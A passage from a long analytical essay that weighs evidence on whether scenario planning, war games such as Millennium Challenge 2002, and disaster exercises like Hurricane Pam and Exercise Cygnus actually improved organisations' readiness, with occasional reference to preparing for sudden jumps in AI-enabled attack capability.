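| Changing the strategy is a serious risk | 10% | 0% |
| A better strategy is a realistic hope | 0% | 10% |
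| A better strategy is not a realistic hope | 16% | 1% |
| Delay | 16% | 2% |
| Passing responsibility to others | 6% | 7% |
| Exaggerating the merits of the current strategy | 11% | 4% |
| Limited search for information or limited planning | 29% | 13% |

The two teams passed responsibility to others about equally often, and ABC, as part of a larger group, could not make some decisions alone. The teams differed more in delay and in hope. Wright and colleagues suggest that consultants use such interviews to find out in advance whether a scenario exercise is likely to work.

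Two companies are too few to establish that, and the researchers knew how both exercises had ended when they compared the quotations. A simpler explanation is that ABC had a good alternative and Beta did not. Beta's managers may have kept their strategy because it was the best one available, in which case no exercise could have rescued them.

Either way, a company should pair a frightening scenario with something its managers can do. If the payments company cannot afford a one-day repair team, and a workshop on fast attacks offers no other answer, its managers may well leave with new reasons to think such attacks are years away. They have less need to deny the danger if the workshop begins with an inexpensive option, the power to disconnect exposed systems. The two cases cannot show how managers behave when time is short. None of the quotations from either company was about having enough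 time to find a new strategy, and in a capability jump managers might not have it.

### A rejection at NASA

At NASA's Johnson Space Center, leaders rejected a set of scenarios but later adopted some of their content. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of the case by Steven González, who worked at NASA for more than thirty years, and the management scholar Loizos Heracleous. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy. NASA's Advanced Planning Office picked a team of unconventional thinkers from outside the leadership, who wrote three scenarios. In these, the centre would concentrate on managing programmes, on excellent operations, or on acting as an "integrator" that connected NASA with commercial and foreign partners.

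Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and assumed that their own dominance would continue. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote alternatives based, as usual, on destinations in space. But they also began discussing the integrator idea there, and continued afterwards. The centre eventually formed alliances, worked with industry, appointed a chief technologist and adopted the scenarios' terms.

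González and Heracleous conclude that scenarios can introduce ideas that gain influence after leaders have rejected them. That may have happened at the Johnson centre, but commercial spaceflight was growing anyway, and the centre would have had reasons to look for partners even without the scenarios. The rest of NASA was changing too. *Logical Incrementalism as a Path to Strategic Agility* (Heracleous, Wawarta and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole agency moving through three strategic alignments over six decades. A fair test would compare the Johnson centre with another NASA centre that had no scenarios.

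González was also a participant. In a 2009 blog post, written as deputy head of the planning office, González predicted that NASA would lead "the international and commercial community" in an integrated programme of human exploration. The post shows that the integrator idea still had support three years after the retreat, but only in the office that had produced it.

Even on the most favourable reading, this kind of influence is too slow for a capability jump. A space centre with a twenty-year strategy can wait several years for an idea to spread. If the payments company's board rejects the repair team this year and approves it three years later, attackers may have had fast tools for most of that time.

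### Scenarios that the law requires

Australia requires large companies to publish climate reports that include scenario analysis. This requirement is a useful test of whether carrying out the exercise is enough to affect decisions. Wade and colleagues examined the public reports of 24 major Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate risk. According to Chermack and colleagues' summary of the results, many companies treated the scenarios as a "box-ticking" exercise. Most gave few details of how they had built the scenarios or used them to inform strategy, and only some could point to concrete changes in investment, business model or risk management.

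The reports also used very different temperatures, data and assumptions, which makes it easy for a company to choose futures in which it does well. The rules allow this. According to *Climate scenarios*, a guide from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, companies must consider the short, medium and long term but may define these periods themselves, and the first reports under the new rules varied widely. Some companies also leave the work to consultants, so their own managers may learn little from it.

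Published reports are an imperfect record of decisions because a company may, for instance, keep a change of investment secret from competitors. Deloitte's *Early insights into Wave 1 of Australian climate reporting* notes that most companies in the first compulsory round used tables to link their climate risks and opportunities to strategic responses and financial effects. These tables are an improvement for readers, but they do not show whether a company chose its responses before it analysed any scenarios.

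Brad Potter and three colleagues studied US companies that voluntarily disclosed climate information between 2018 and 2022. In *Beyond Disclosure*, Potter explains that companies that analysed scenarios had higher market values, especially if they used the analysis to inform strategy. He thinks investors were responding to signs that a company took climate risk seriously. If so, the higher value reflects investors' opinion of the company, and nobody has yet tested whether that opinion holds up in a shock. Companies also chose whether to disclose, and well-run ones may have been more willing to.

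### Whether prepared companies earn more

The study that most directly links planning to later profits is Rohrbeck and Kum's *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018). They surveyed multinational companies in Europe in the autumn of 2008, then looked up their profits and market values for 2015. They report that well-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than average and that their market value grew 200% more. However, the sample was small and the standard of proof was lenient.

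Rohrbeck and Kum asked managers 35 questions about their firm's foresight practices and 10 about how complex and changeable its environment was. They used the answers to rate the firm's practices and its need for foresight, each on a four-level scale. They called a firm "vigilant" if the two levels matched, "neurotic" if its practices exceeded its need, "vulnerable" if its practices fell one level short, and "in danger" if they fell further short. Only the vigilant firms, 36% of the sample, counted as well prepared.

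Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 firms and 135 took part, but 52 of these gave incomplete or inconsistent answers, which left 83. They found profit figures for 70 of the 83, and market values for the 42 that were listed on a stock exchange. The main result, on profit, therefore covers 15% of the firms invited, and the result on market value covers 9%. Firms that agree to a long questionnaire about foresight may be unusually interested in it. If any of the 13 firms without profit figures had gone bankrupt or been taken over, the study also left out some of the outcomes that matter most.

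Vigilant firms had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 12% across all firms. The description "33% more profitable" is arithmetically correct, because the difference of four percentage points is a third of 12. A gap that size would matter to any company, and it is even larger when vigilant firms are compared only with the others. Neurotic and vulnerable firms earned about 10%, and firms in danger about 9%.

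The vigilant firms' market value grew by an average of 75% over the seven years, compared with 25% for the whole sample, or about 8.3% a year compared with 3.2%. If 36% of the 42 listed firms were vigilant, there were only about 15 of them, so a few exceptional companies could have produced much of the gap. For instance, two firms whose value grew fivefold would account for 53 of the 75 percentage points. The starting date adds uncertainty because stock markets were crashing in the autumn of 2008, and firms whose shares had fallen unusually far had more to regain.

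Rohrbeck and Kum compared the most profitable fifth of firms in each industry with the least profitable fifth. In 2015, 63% of the most profitable group were firms that had been vigilant in 2008, compared with 24% of the least profitable group. They treated any difference of more than 15 percentage points as significant and did not use standard tests to check whether chance could explain their results.

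A rough calculation shows how weak the 15-point rule is. Suppose 14 of the 70 firms (a fifth) are outperformers, another 14 are underperformers, and each firm has a 36% chance of being vigilant regardless of its profits. The two groups will then differ by more than 15 points about one time in three. Chance would produce a gap as large as the actual 39 points only about 3% of the time. The main comparison might therefore pass a standard test, but readers cannot rely on the word "significant" elsewhere in the study.

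Surprisingly, outperformers in 2008 were less well prepared than underperformers. Rohrbeck and Kum see this as support for their conclusion, arguing that if good management simply produced both foresight and profits, the most profitable firms of 2008 should also have been the best prepared. They suggest that successful firms felt no need to prepare, while struggling firms did, and that the benefits of preparing took years to arrive.

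This is a reasonable answer to the simplest form of reverse causation, in which rich firms can afford planning departments, but it does not account for firms in recovery. A struggling firm might hire new managers who cut costs, replace old products and set up a foresight unit. Profits would then rise after the unit appeared, even if it had not helped. A relationship that changes direction between two years could also be partly noise in a small sample.

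Recovery also affects another of the study's tests, which tracked firms' moves between the bottom fifth, the middle and the top fifth of their industry. Of the vigilant firms, 40% moved up, 55% stayed where they were and 5% moved down. The 5% was a single firm, so there were about 20 vigilant firms, and about eight of them rose. Firms that start low have more room to rise, and many recover from a bad year without any foresight. This might explain why vigilant firms moved up, but not why they ended up ahead of the others. Of the less prepared firms, 9% rose, and Rohrbeck and Kum grouped the other 91% together as firms that fell or stayed where they were, so they treated staying put as a bad result for these firms but a good one for vigilant firms.

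They also looked for causes in interviews and public documents, but only at firms that fitted the pattern they had predicted. One carmaker had scouting teams in Silicon Valley, Asia and Berlin, and launched successful models for young drivers. A telecoms company did no systematic scouting, and its revenues stagnated. These cases show how foresight might help a firm, but a stricter check would have included the vigilant firm that fell and the unprepared firms that rose.

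None of the study's 35 questions about foresight practices mentions scenarios, which is the greatest difficulty in applying its results to scenario planning. The questions cover whether a firm scans its political and technological surroundings, shares information freely, challenges its assumptions and rewards staff for spotting change. A firm could score highly without writing a scenario. A firm in stable surroundings could even be classed as vigilant while doing little foresight of any kind. Only 29% of firms reached the upper two levels of practice, while 36% were vigilant, so some vigilant firms must have been at the lower two. The neurotic firms, which did more foresight than they seemed to need, had the worst record on market value, with an average loss of 6%. If the study is right, companies should match their foresight to their circumstances, but it does not show whether scenarios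 are the best way to do so.

### Studies of scenario planning itself

Researchers have rarely measured the effect of scenario planning on its own. Balarezo and Nielsen found 409 articles on the subject, selected the 137 that offered theory, evidence or detailed cases, and identified only two that tested whether scenario planning improves a company's performance.

Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) studied companies in two British industries. Scenario use was associated with faster growth, higher profitability and a higher return on capital, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may be more likely to use scenario planning. Balarezo and Nielsen call the support for better financial results mild. They add that the sample was small, that the study did not control for other influences, and that scenario users did worse on some non-financial measures.

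In the second study, Visser and Chermack (2009) interviewed senior managers at nine companies, who thought scenario planning had contributed to performance. Managers who have spent months on a project are not the best judges of its value, and the companies used such different processes that comparing them means little. Balarezo and Nielsen conclude that the evidence does not support a positive link between scenario planning and performance, but two weak studies cannot rule one out.

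Abuzaid (2018) later surveyed 121 multinationals in Jordan and found that companies that did more scenario planning also reported better finances, customer results, learning and internal processes. Abuzaid recommends that managers adopt the method. But the data came from a questionnaire, and a manager who thinks well of the company is likely to rate both its planning and its results highly. That alone could produce all four correlations.

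Trouble also appears to lead companies to plan, which could make scenario planning look harmful. Balarezo and Nielsen cite 1983 research by Linneman and Klein, which found that American companies used scenarios substantially more after a series of external shocks.

### The Covid-19 shock

The Covid-19 pandemic could have been a fairer test, because it struck nearly every company within a few weeks. Researchers could have checked whether companies that were using scenarios by the end of 2019 restored supplies or moved staff to remote work faster than similar companies that were not. No one seems to have published such a study.

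There is better evidence that the pandemic led organisations to plan than that earlier planning helped them. In a survey during the pandemic, 85% of organisations said they had accelerated their contingency and scenario planning or intended to, according to *How Scenario Planning Helped NASA Adapt Fast to Covid-19*, a blog post from the business research organisation APQC. Before the pandemic, companies had been using scenarios less and less. Planning that starts after a shock can help with its later stages, but it cannot provide equipment or trained staff for the first weeks. The post's evidence that earlier scenarios had helped comes from an email interview with a NASA adviser and includes no comparison group.

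Schoemaker and Phadnis instead credit some of the best responses to agility, the ability to deal quickly with disruptions that nobody anticipated. While more than a hundred container ships waited outside Los Angeles and Long Beach, some companies chartered private cargo ships and sent them to other ports. Others found new suppliers in Mexico and brought the goods in by land. Schoemaker and Phadnis regard agility as a complement to scenario planning, which they think is better suited to large shifts in the business environment.

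A capability jump could be both a large shift and a sudden disruption. Scenarios would be most useful if they included abrupt changes, but many do not. Balarezo and Nielsen cite a review by van Notten and colleagues, which found that only half of 22 scenario studies contained a discontinuity, meaning a break with existing trends. If the payments company's four futures all assume that attackers improve gradually, its board could follow every recommendation and still have no one on call when a much better model comes out.

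## War games and scenarios in defence

People who write their own scenarios can leave out the sudden change that would hurt them most. A war game makes this less likely because an opponent looks for what the planners have overlooked. Armed forces have played war games for generations, so some of the games can be compared with the wars that followed.

### How a game can change a force

In May 2022, more than 200 people from over 40 organisations took part in a war game for the US Navy on how to keep ships supplied in a Pacific war while an enemy attacks the supply lines. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of the Pentagon's war games by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes this game and the steps that most defence games share.

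A sponsor with a decision to make, here the Navy's head of logistics, asks the question and usually pays for the game. A provider, here the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, designs and runs it. Some players command their own side ("Blue") and others the enemy ("Red"). When the two sides meet, umpires decide what happens, using their own judgement or a table of probabilities. If a Red submarine attacks a Blue tanker, for example, the table might give it a 40% chance of success, and the umpire rolls dice. The provider records the moves and the players' insights, then reports to the sponsor, who can use or ignore the results.

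Any gain in readiness depends on that last step. The sponsor might rewrite doctrine (the agreed way of fighting), change what crews practise, test an idea with real ships, or feed the findings into capability-based planning, which works out what forces a range of scenarios would require. The Navy concluded that investments giving commanders more flexibility, many of them fairly cheap, would make its supply system more resilient. It intended to use this finding when organising and funding its forces, but that intention alone would not improve readiness.

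Officials told GAO that nobody should justify a major decision with a single game. Repeating a game gives Red more chances to find a flaw in the plan. If Red has a 30% chance of finding a flaw in each game, the chance of missing it is 70% in one game but only about 3% across ten independent games (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). Repetition does not help if the umpires' table is wrong, because every game then contains the same error.

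### The Naval War College between the wars

The most famous success of war gaming is the US Navy's preparation for war with Japan. The Pentagon still credits games with key contributions to its planning for the Pacific, according to GAO. In the 1920s and 1930s, officers at the Naval War College moved model ships across a floor marked as an ocean, while umpires calculated the damage from tables of gunfire and armour. Japan, code-named Orange, was the enemy in most of the large campaign games.

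Many officers at first expected the fleet to sail straight across the Pacific, relieve the Philippines and win one great battle. In the games, such a fleet tended to arrive worn down and short of fuel, thousands of miles from a dockyard. By the mid-1930s the Navy's planners favoured a slower advance, capturing islands and turning them into bases, which is roughly how the United States later fought. The planners also had reasons besides the games to change their minds. A 1922 treaty had barred the United States from fortifying its islands in the western Pacific, so the difficulty was apparent from the distances alone.

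The games' influence on aircraft carriers is easier to trace. Joseph Reeves, who taught tactics at the college in the mid-1920s, learned from the games that a carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could get into the air at once. In 1925 he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft. He made the crew of the Langley, the Navy's first carrier, launch and recover planes faster and park them on deck, and within a few years the ship was operating about three times as many planes. Reeves could train sailors to apply the finding because he had the authority and a ship to try it on.

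The players did not anticipate Japan's long-range torpedoes or its skill in night fighting, which surprised American crews off Guadalcanal in 1942. More games could not have revealed the torpedo, because it was missing from the umpires' tables. The players also did not foresee how much damage American submarines would do to Japan's merchant shipping, since the Navy had expected submarines mainly to attack warships.

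Chester Nimitz, who studied at the college in 1922–23 and commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, told an audience there in 1960 that nothing in the war had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. Advocates of war gaming have quoted the remark ever since. It is good evidence that a senior commander found his training useful, but he was praising his old college fifteen years after a victory, and taken literally the remark is false. Nimitz got his command because the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 had surprised his predecessor. American carriers had rehearsed such a raid in a live exercise in February 1932, approaching Hawaii undetected and attacking at dawn on a Sunday, yet the base was not ready for the real attack nearly ten years later. American shipyards also built far more ships than Japan's, which would have helped even a badly prepared navy.

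Japan's navy also held a war game before the Battle of Midway. The opposing side, Red, sank several Japanese carriers, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the senior officers who had planned the operation, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002). American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in the actual battle in June 1942. Umpires can reasonably restore a ship if an unlucky dice roll sank it and the players still have things to learn, but this is dangerous if the planners then act as though the same loss could not happen at sea.

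### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, the controllers of a much larger American game, Millennium Challenge 2002, also had to decide what to do about a sunken fleet. Congress had ordered the game, which cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations, some in the field and others at computers. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, called it the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date" in its final report. The main concept was "rapid decisive operations", which relied on better information and fast, well-chosen strikes to defeat an enemy quickly. General William Kernan, who headed the command, promised reporters "free play" in which the opposing force could win, according to an Army Times article quoted in the blog post *Recommended reading* (2008).

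Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the commander of Red's forces in the Gulf. He gave his account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report written just after the exercise. Blue had sent Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper took this as the start of a war and struck first, with a combined attack by missiles, aircraft and ships.

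A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare judged that the attack had put a large part of the fleet out of action, including big amphibious ships that carry marines. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that they had worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. A fault in the simulation did prevent some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. But when the naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, the result changed for only one ship, the cruiser Antietam, which survived.

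Blue went on to win with most of its fleet restored. Van Riper lists many other interventions and the reasons the controllers gave him for them.

| What the controllers did | Their reason | Van Riper's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Put Blue's fleet in the Gulf before play began | Blue could not revise its orders in the interval | Red could not lay mines or attack ships on their way in |
| Stopped Red from starting major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | They had too few staff to run the game at night | Red could not put Blue under realistic pressure |
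| Refused to let terrorists shoot down a Blue transport aircraft | They could not interrupt the computer program tracking the deployment | Blue was free to concentrate on other problems |
| Refused to let Red use chemical weapons | The attack did not suit the Red general's character; later, Blue's response would have been too secret for the exercise | Red lost its most important unconventional weapon |
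| Had Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough forces to take all four | The surrender may have hidden a failure of Blue's intelligence |

The U.S. Naval Institute reports a different reason for the ban on chemical weapons: Red would have had to attack real American troops.

From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions to Red's chief of staff. Red's air defences had to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. If that failed, the controllers would turn the defences off themselves. The simulated battlefield had to match the live troops' timetable, which included an airborne operation. Blue could not find Red's commander either, so from 5 August the controllers scripted his location each day until a raid killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

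Vice Admiral Marty Mayer of Joint Forces Command said that Van Riper had been free in some parts of the exercise and constrained in others so that the experiment could go ahead. A spokesman, Captain John Carman, said the game had properly validated all the main concepts. Mayer's point is fair, because it would make little sense to send thousands of troops home over the loss of a simulated fleet when they can still learn from practising a landing. Carman's claim is much harder to defend, because a game cannot test a concept once the controllers have decided that it will succeed.

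Van Riper had commanded the side that lost by decree, so he was not a neutral witness. But his report is more measured than his reputation suggests. He rates several defects as minor, including news coverage biased towards Blue, and accepts that the exercise may have been useful as training. His first strike does not prove that a real enemy could have sunk the fleet, because Blue's ships began the game already in the Gulf. He objected to this starting position, but it also put the ships within his reach.

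Blue's failure to see the attack coming deserved more attention than the number of ships it lost. An intelligence summary had noted that Red was practising to hit a valuable American ship with several kinds of weapon at almost the same time. On 26 July Red rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use. Blue had the kind of evidence that scenario planners hope to get from signposts, but did not act on it.

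In a television interview quoted in *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025), Van Riper says that the wasted money angered him less than the decision to pass an unvalidated idea on to operational forces. Outsiders had to wait to check his account because the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of his report after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it in 2013.

### What happens to the results

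Even people inside the Pentagon have trouble learning the results of earlier games, so secrecy is only part of the problem. In 2015 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, launched a campaign to revive war gaming, with a fund of $10 million a year and a shared repository for results. Five years later, War on the Rocks noted that nobody knew whether the department's games were working. When GAO reviewed the repository, several officials in the armed services did not know it existed, and others wrongly thought that nobody maintained it. Only games paid for by the fund had to be included. The Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff were also building separate databases and had only begun to link them.

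As a result, a sponsor can pay for a game without knowing that another command has already played it, and researchers cannot easily compare many games about the same enemy. Colonel Garrett Heath, whose Joint Staff division managed the fund and the repository, was confident that both would help organisations share what they learned. GAO's interviews suggest that organisations had shared little.

GAO found ten sets of quality guidelines in use across the department. They shared 13 principles covering design, play and analysis, so designers broadly agree on what a good game requires. Sponsors have less interest in following the principles when the result might embarrass them. Officials told GAO that some providers inside the department lacked independence from their sponsors, and that contractors had a financial reason to please them. One command suspected an aerospace company of using a game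 to promote weapons it was selling. Game staff at the Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory have some protection from this pressure because they are outside the sponsor's chain of command.

*The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, makes the harsher criticism that bad data and bias influence many reports. It recommends a central organisation to run games. That might make results easier to find, but a centre that depended on senior leaders for its budget could face the same pressure to please them.

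Defence organisations also struggle to run war games quickly. The Naval War College could meet only about 40% of the demand for its games, and eight of the eleven combatant commands, which direct operations in a region or field such as space, said they lacked resources for games. Their officials told GAO that without dedicated staff they could not run games quickly when conditions changed. Outside research centres could also take a long time to write their reports. A command that has to wait months for a game would get little help from it during a capability jump.

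Officials across the department said it was difficult to trace a policy to any one game, since games work best in a series alongside experiments and modelling. Using games this way is sensible, but it makes the claim that they influence decisions hard to disprove. For example, the Space Force credits its Schriever games, which began in 2001, with influencing national space policy and the creation of joint operations centres. GAO reports this claim but does not test whether the same changes would have happened without the games.

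The Pentagon accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed seven as open in December 2025. The Navy, the Air Force and the Space Force had carried out theirs, which concerned education and qualifications for people who run games. The Navy now has qualification requirements for game directors, developers and analysts. The department had not completed any of the five recommendations on assessing its providers, sharing data or keeping a common calendar of games, and it had given GAO no update on the studies it had promised. Better-trained designers will help, but their findings can still go unread.

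### The Coast Guard's long experiment with scenarios

Scenario planning in the US Coast Guard has a longer and better-documented history than in most organisations. The service was good at reacting to emergencies, but when Admiral James Loy became its head in 1998, he wanted it to think further ahead as well. This led to a project called Long View, which later became a repeating four-year cycle, Project Evergreen. Cherryflava's *How thinking long-term can improve how you manage in the short-term*, a blog post that quotes research by J. Peter Scoblic at length, describes how Long View worked. Staff and consultants crossed four uncertainties instead of the usual two, including the strength of the economy and the level of threat to American society, and developed five of the 16 resulting futures. In one, "Balkanized America", terrorists frequently struck the United States. Workshops then produced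 ten strategies that looked useful in every future.

The programme's most celebrated product is "maritime domain awareness", the idea that agencies should pool what they know about activity at sea. McDermott and Kennedy call it one of Evergreen's biggest innovations. In its own history of the programme, the U.S. Coast Guard (2013) says that Long View developed the idea two years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that it became central to the service's work after them. The Coast Guard also says that the underlying idea, comprehensive information sharing, came from a national security commission. Even without any scenarios, the attacks would have given the Coast Guard strong reasons to learn more about approaching ships.

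The same history shows that the service had prepared little by then. A 2002 review concluded that the Coast Guard would have been readier for the attacks if it had implemented the Long View strategies decisively. Uptake had been uneven, mainly because the strategies had no place in the budget process. After the attacks, reservists served far longer than they had expected, and the service pushed some small boats and their crews beyond their limits. None of the five scenarios centred on a long period of terrorism, but a better scenario would not have provided more boats.

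The next round began in 2003 and produced eleven strategies, which also had little immediate effect. One senior officer said the service had lacked "the courage to follow (or believe in) our own judgment". But the Coast Guard credits the scenarios with parts of its 2007 maritime strategy and with the Deployable Operations Group, which its head ordered in 2006. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, the programme also identified cyberspace as a strategic priority and helped prompt senior leaders to act. Much of this credit, however, comes from the people who ran the programme, and the attacks of 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005 had given the service other reasons to change.

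Scoblic gives the most careful favourable account of Evergreen. His Harvard Business School dissertation, *Learning from the Future* (2020), is a qualitative study that concludes the programme helped the Coast Guard plan for the long term while also acting in the present. In *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, he adds that the exercises cost little and that even sceptics saw value in them. His sources include Loy, who started the programme, and Admiral Thad Allen, who led the Coast Guard from 2006 to 2010. They are well placed to describe how their own thinking changed, and the sceptics' agreement makes the testimony on that point fairly strong. The testimony is much weaker evidence that the Coast Guard bought different equipment or performed better.

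The available evidence on budgets is unfavourable. RAND researchers concluded in 2020 that none of the documents that inform the Coast Guard's budget had a robust connection with Evergreen, according to CNAS's *The Coast Guard* (2022). After the 2001 attacks, RAND found that the ships and aircraft the service planned to buy would meet only about 60% of its new needs. A 2011 analysis, after more than a decade of scenarios, reached the same result. Congress controls the money, so the planners were not solely to blame, but CNAS argues that a service without a clear account of the future it wants will struggle to justify a larger budget request.

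CNAS also scored eight Coast Guard strategy documents for strategic thinking. The documents got between one and three points out of 15, while a Marine Corps document got all 15. This comparison is weaker evidence against the Coast Guard than it appears, because a single author devised the scoring and chose the Marine Corps as a model for having recently transformed itself.

Evergreen is still running. *Paratus Futurum* (Ziegler, 2024) describes a strategic game for the programme, and *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond* (Shapiro, 2025) reports new studies of space, Antarctica and the seabed. Evergreen's survival suggests that leaders find it worth its modest cost, though it may also have survived because it seldom competes with ships for funding.

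### When a game changes the plan

The Naval War College could let its fleet lose because no landing or purchase depended on the result, and a new class of officers would play the crossing again. At Millennium Challenge, by contrast, the command promoting the concept also ran the test, and live troops were waiting for Blue to clear the way. Good umpires can do little under those conditions. The organisers would have done better to hold a small free game first, while they could still change the plan, and practise the landings later as training.

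A game that supports an existing plan may still have worked, since the plan may be good. In 2020 the Marine Corps announced Force Design 2030, a ten-year programme to cut some kinds of unit, reorganise others and reduce its personnel. The Corps told GAO that it based these choices on war games, experiments and exercises. But its commandant had already argued for radical change, so the games may have confirmed a new plan just as other games confirm old ones. Outsiders could judge whether the games had shaped the plan if they knew what the Corps expected before each game and what it changed afterwards. The Corps has said it will publish unclassified reports within 90 days, which would help if they include the results that went against the plan.

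The interwar navy also had about twenty years to repeat its games and test the findings at sea. A ministry rehearsing an AI crisis, or the payments company preparing for faster attackers, may have only a few months. Either can still decide before play begins which result would make it change its plan. If the attackers shut down the company's clearing system in the first ten minutes of a day-long game, the organisers can switch it back on so that everyone else gets practice, but the report to the board should begin with the shutdown.

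## Emergency exercises and the disasters that followed them

A report that begins with the shutdown helps the payments company only if somebody acts on it. Emergency planners face this problem more often than navies do, because floods, epidemics and bombings are more common than naval wars. Several times, officials have rehearsed a disaster and then faced a real one of the same kind within weeks or a few years. Their records show which problems they found in the exercise, what they did about them, and what happened when the real disaster came.

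These cases are not a fair sample, because public inquiries investigate responses that went badly, not floods that a city's repaired pumps kept out. But inquiries can often demand emails and question witnesses under oath, so their evidence is better than most of what businesses and armed forces publish about themselves.

### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In July 2004, more than 300 officials spent eight days in Louisiana planning for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina, traces the project back to 1998, when a real hurricane turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. State officials asked FEMA in August 2000 for money to plan for a direct hit and got no answer. Work began in late 2001 but kept stalling until March 2004, when FEMA approved funds that the state had to spend by the end of September.

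The organisers had six weeks to prepare, too little time to write a plan and then test it, so they held the exercise first and wrote the plan from the results. FEMA found their proposal too expensive, so they dropped six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm, which other plans already covered.

In the scenario, a slow-moving hurricane flooded the city, killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 others needing evacuation. Katrina, which struck on 29 August 2005, killed fewer than 2,000, partly because most residents had already left. Apart from the death toll, the scenario was a good guide to the problems that followed.

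| What the planners foresaw | What they had done before Katrina | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuers would have to leave people on high ground and go back for others | Worked out the method and planned three centres where medical staff would screen survivors | Crews rescued thousands of people and used two of the three centres |
| Rescued people would need buses | Proposed placing 600 buses and 1,200 drivers nearby 50 hours before landfall, but nobody arranged them | Some people waited for days on dry ground without food or water |
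| Hospitals would lose power with patients inside | Left the plan for moving patients unfinished | Floodwater trapped patients in hospitals and nursing homes |

The shortage of buses could have been identified without an exercise, because a study FEMA published in 2002 had shown that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport. Even the 600 buses, with 50 seats each, would have had to make seven to ten full trips to move everyone in the scenario. At a workshop in July 2005, participants judged that they were "less than 10% done" with planning for buses and passengers. The head of New Orleans's emergency office told them that the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. FEMA received a draft transport plan two days before the storm.

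A follow-up session planned for September 2004 did not take place because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of the $1.5 million it had committed to the project by August 2005. If the session had dealt with transport, the planners would have had eleven months to arrange buses instead of one. The Senate committee reasonably thinks that Louisiana should have paid. Even so, another workshop might not have produced the drivers, because officials had already known for three years about the 100,000 people who needed transport, and no agency had signed the necessary contracts with bus companies.

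The Hurricane Pam exercise improved the response to Katrina. On the night before landfall, staff at FEMA's coordination centre went through the draft plan and found tasks that nobody had started. FEMA also brought in planners from IEM, the contractor that had run the exercise, to remind officials what they had agreed. IEM's president and FEMA's former head of response both believe that the response would have been worse without the exercise. They had an interest in thinking so, but emails from the time show officials using the plan. The Senate found overall, in *Hurricane Katrina*, that officials used some of the draft ideas successfully but neglected many of the warnings.

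### Two influenza exercises before Covid-19

In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government, health and emergency services spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) drew 22 detailed lessons from it. Its main conclusion was that Britain's preparations were "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The report called for a single account of how organisations' plans fitted together, emergency laws drafted in advance, research into how the public would react, and more capacity in social care and mortuaries.

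Officials carried out the legal recommendation by drafting a pandemic bill, which ministers used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Parliament passed the act within days. Social care fared much worse. Local participants in Cygnus had doubted that care homes could cope if hospitals sent them patients to free up beds. In the spring of 2020, hospitals sent thousands of patients to care homes, many of whom had not been tested for Covid-19.

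By then the government had finished acting on fewer than half of the 22 lessons. From 2018 it had moved many emergency planners to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Secrecy also hindered preparation. Peters reports in *Lloyd*, a news story in the local government magazine The MJ, that the public inquiry into the pandemic heard Whitehall had kept the lessons of Cygnus from local government. Councils are responsible for adult social care in England, so many of those who needed to prepare care homes did not know the exercise's findings.

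The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, came much closer to the pandemic. The series began with a tabletop exercise in January 2019 and ended in August with a four-day functional exercise, in which staff practise coordinating a response (City of Chicago, 2019). IEM's *Pandemic Data for HHS’s Crimson Contagion Exercise* calls Crimson Contagion the most extensive functional exercise the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had ever held, covering 12 states. IEM, the contractor from Hurricane Pam, supplied the invented case data. In the scenario, tourists carried H7N9, a strain of influenza, out of China, 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill, and 586,000 died.

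HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists legal powers, funding and planning first among its findings. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, the department lacked the money for a severe pandemic, and American factories could not make enough protective equipment. All three problems recurred within months. In March 2020 the White House moved leadership of the response from HHS to FEMA, while states competed with one another for masks.

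HuffPost, relaying a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. That is true, but it had little time to act. HHS completed the final report in January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19. Five months is enough for an agency to settle who is in charge, but hardly enough to build a mask industry. The government had already known about the mask shortage for years, because it had never replaced most of the masks it handed out during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

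A lack of plans was not the main problem in either country. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), a review of earlier after-action findings and the Covid-19 response, notes that federal departments had developed a range of joint plans for major biological incidents. In *Module 1 report* (2024), Baroness Hallett, who chairs the British inquiry, describes "reams of documentation" and planning guidance that was neither robust nor flexible enough. She writes that in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world.

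### Preparing for the wrong variant

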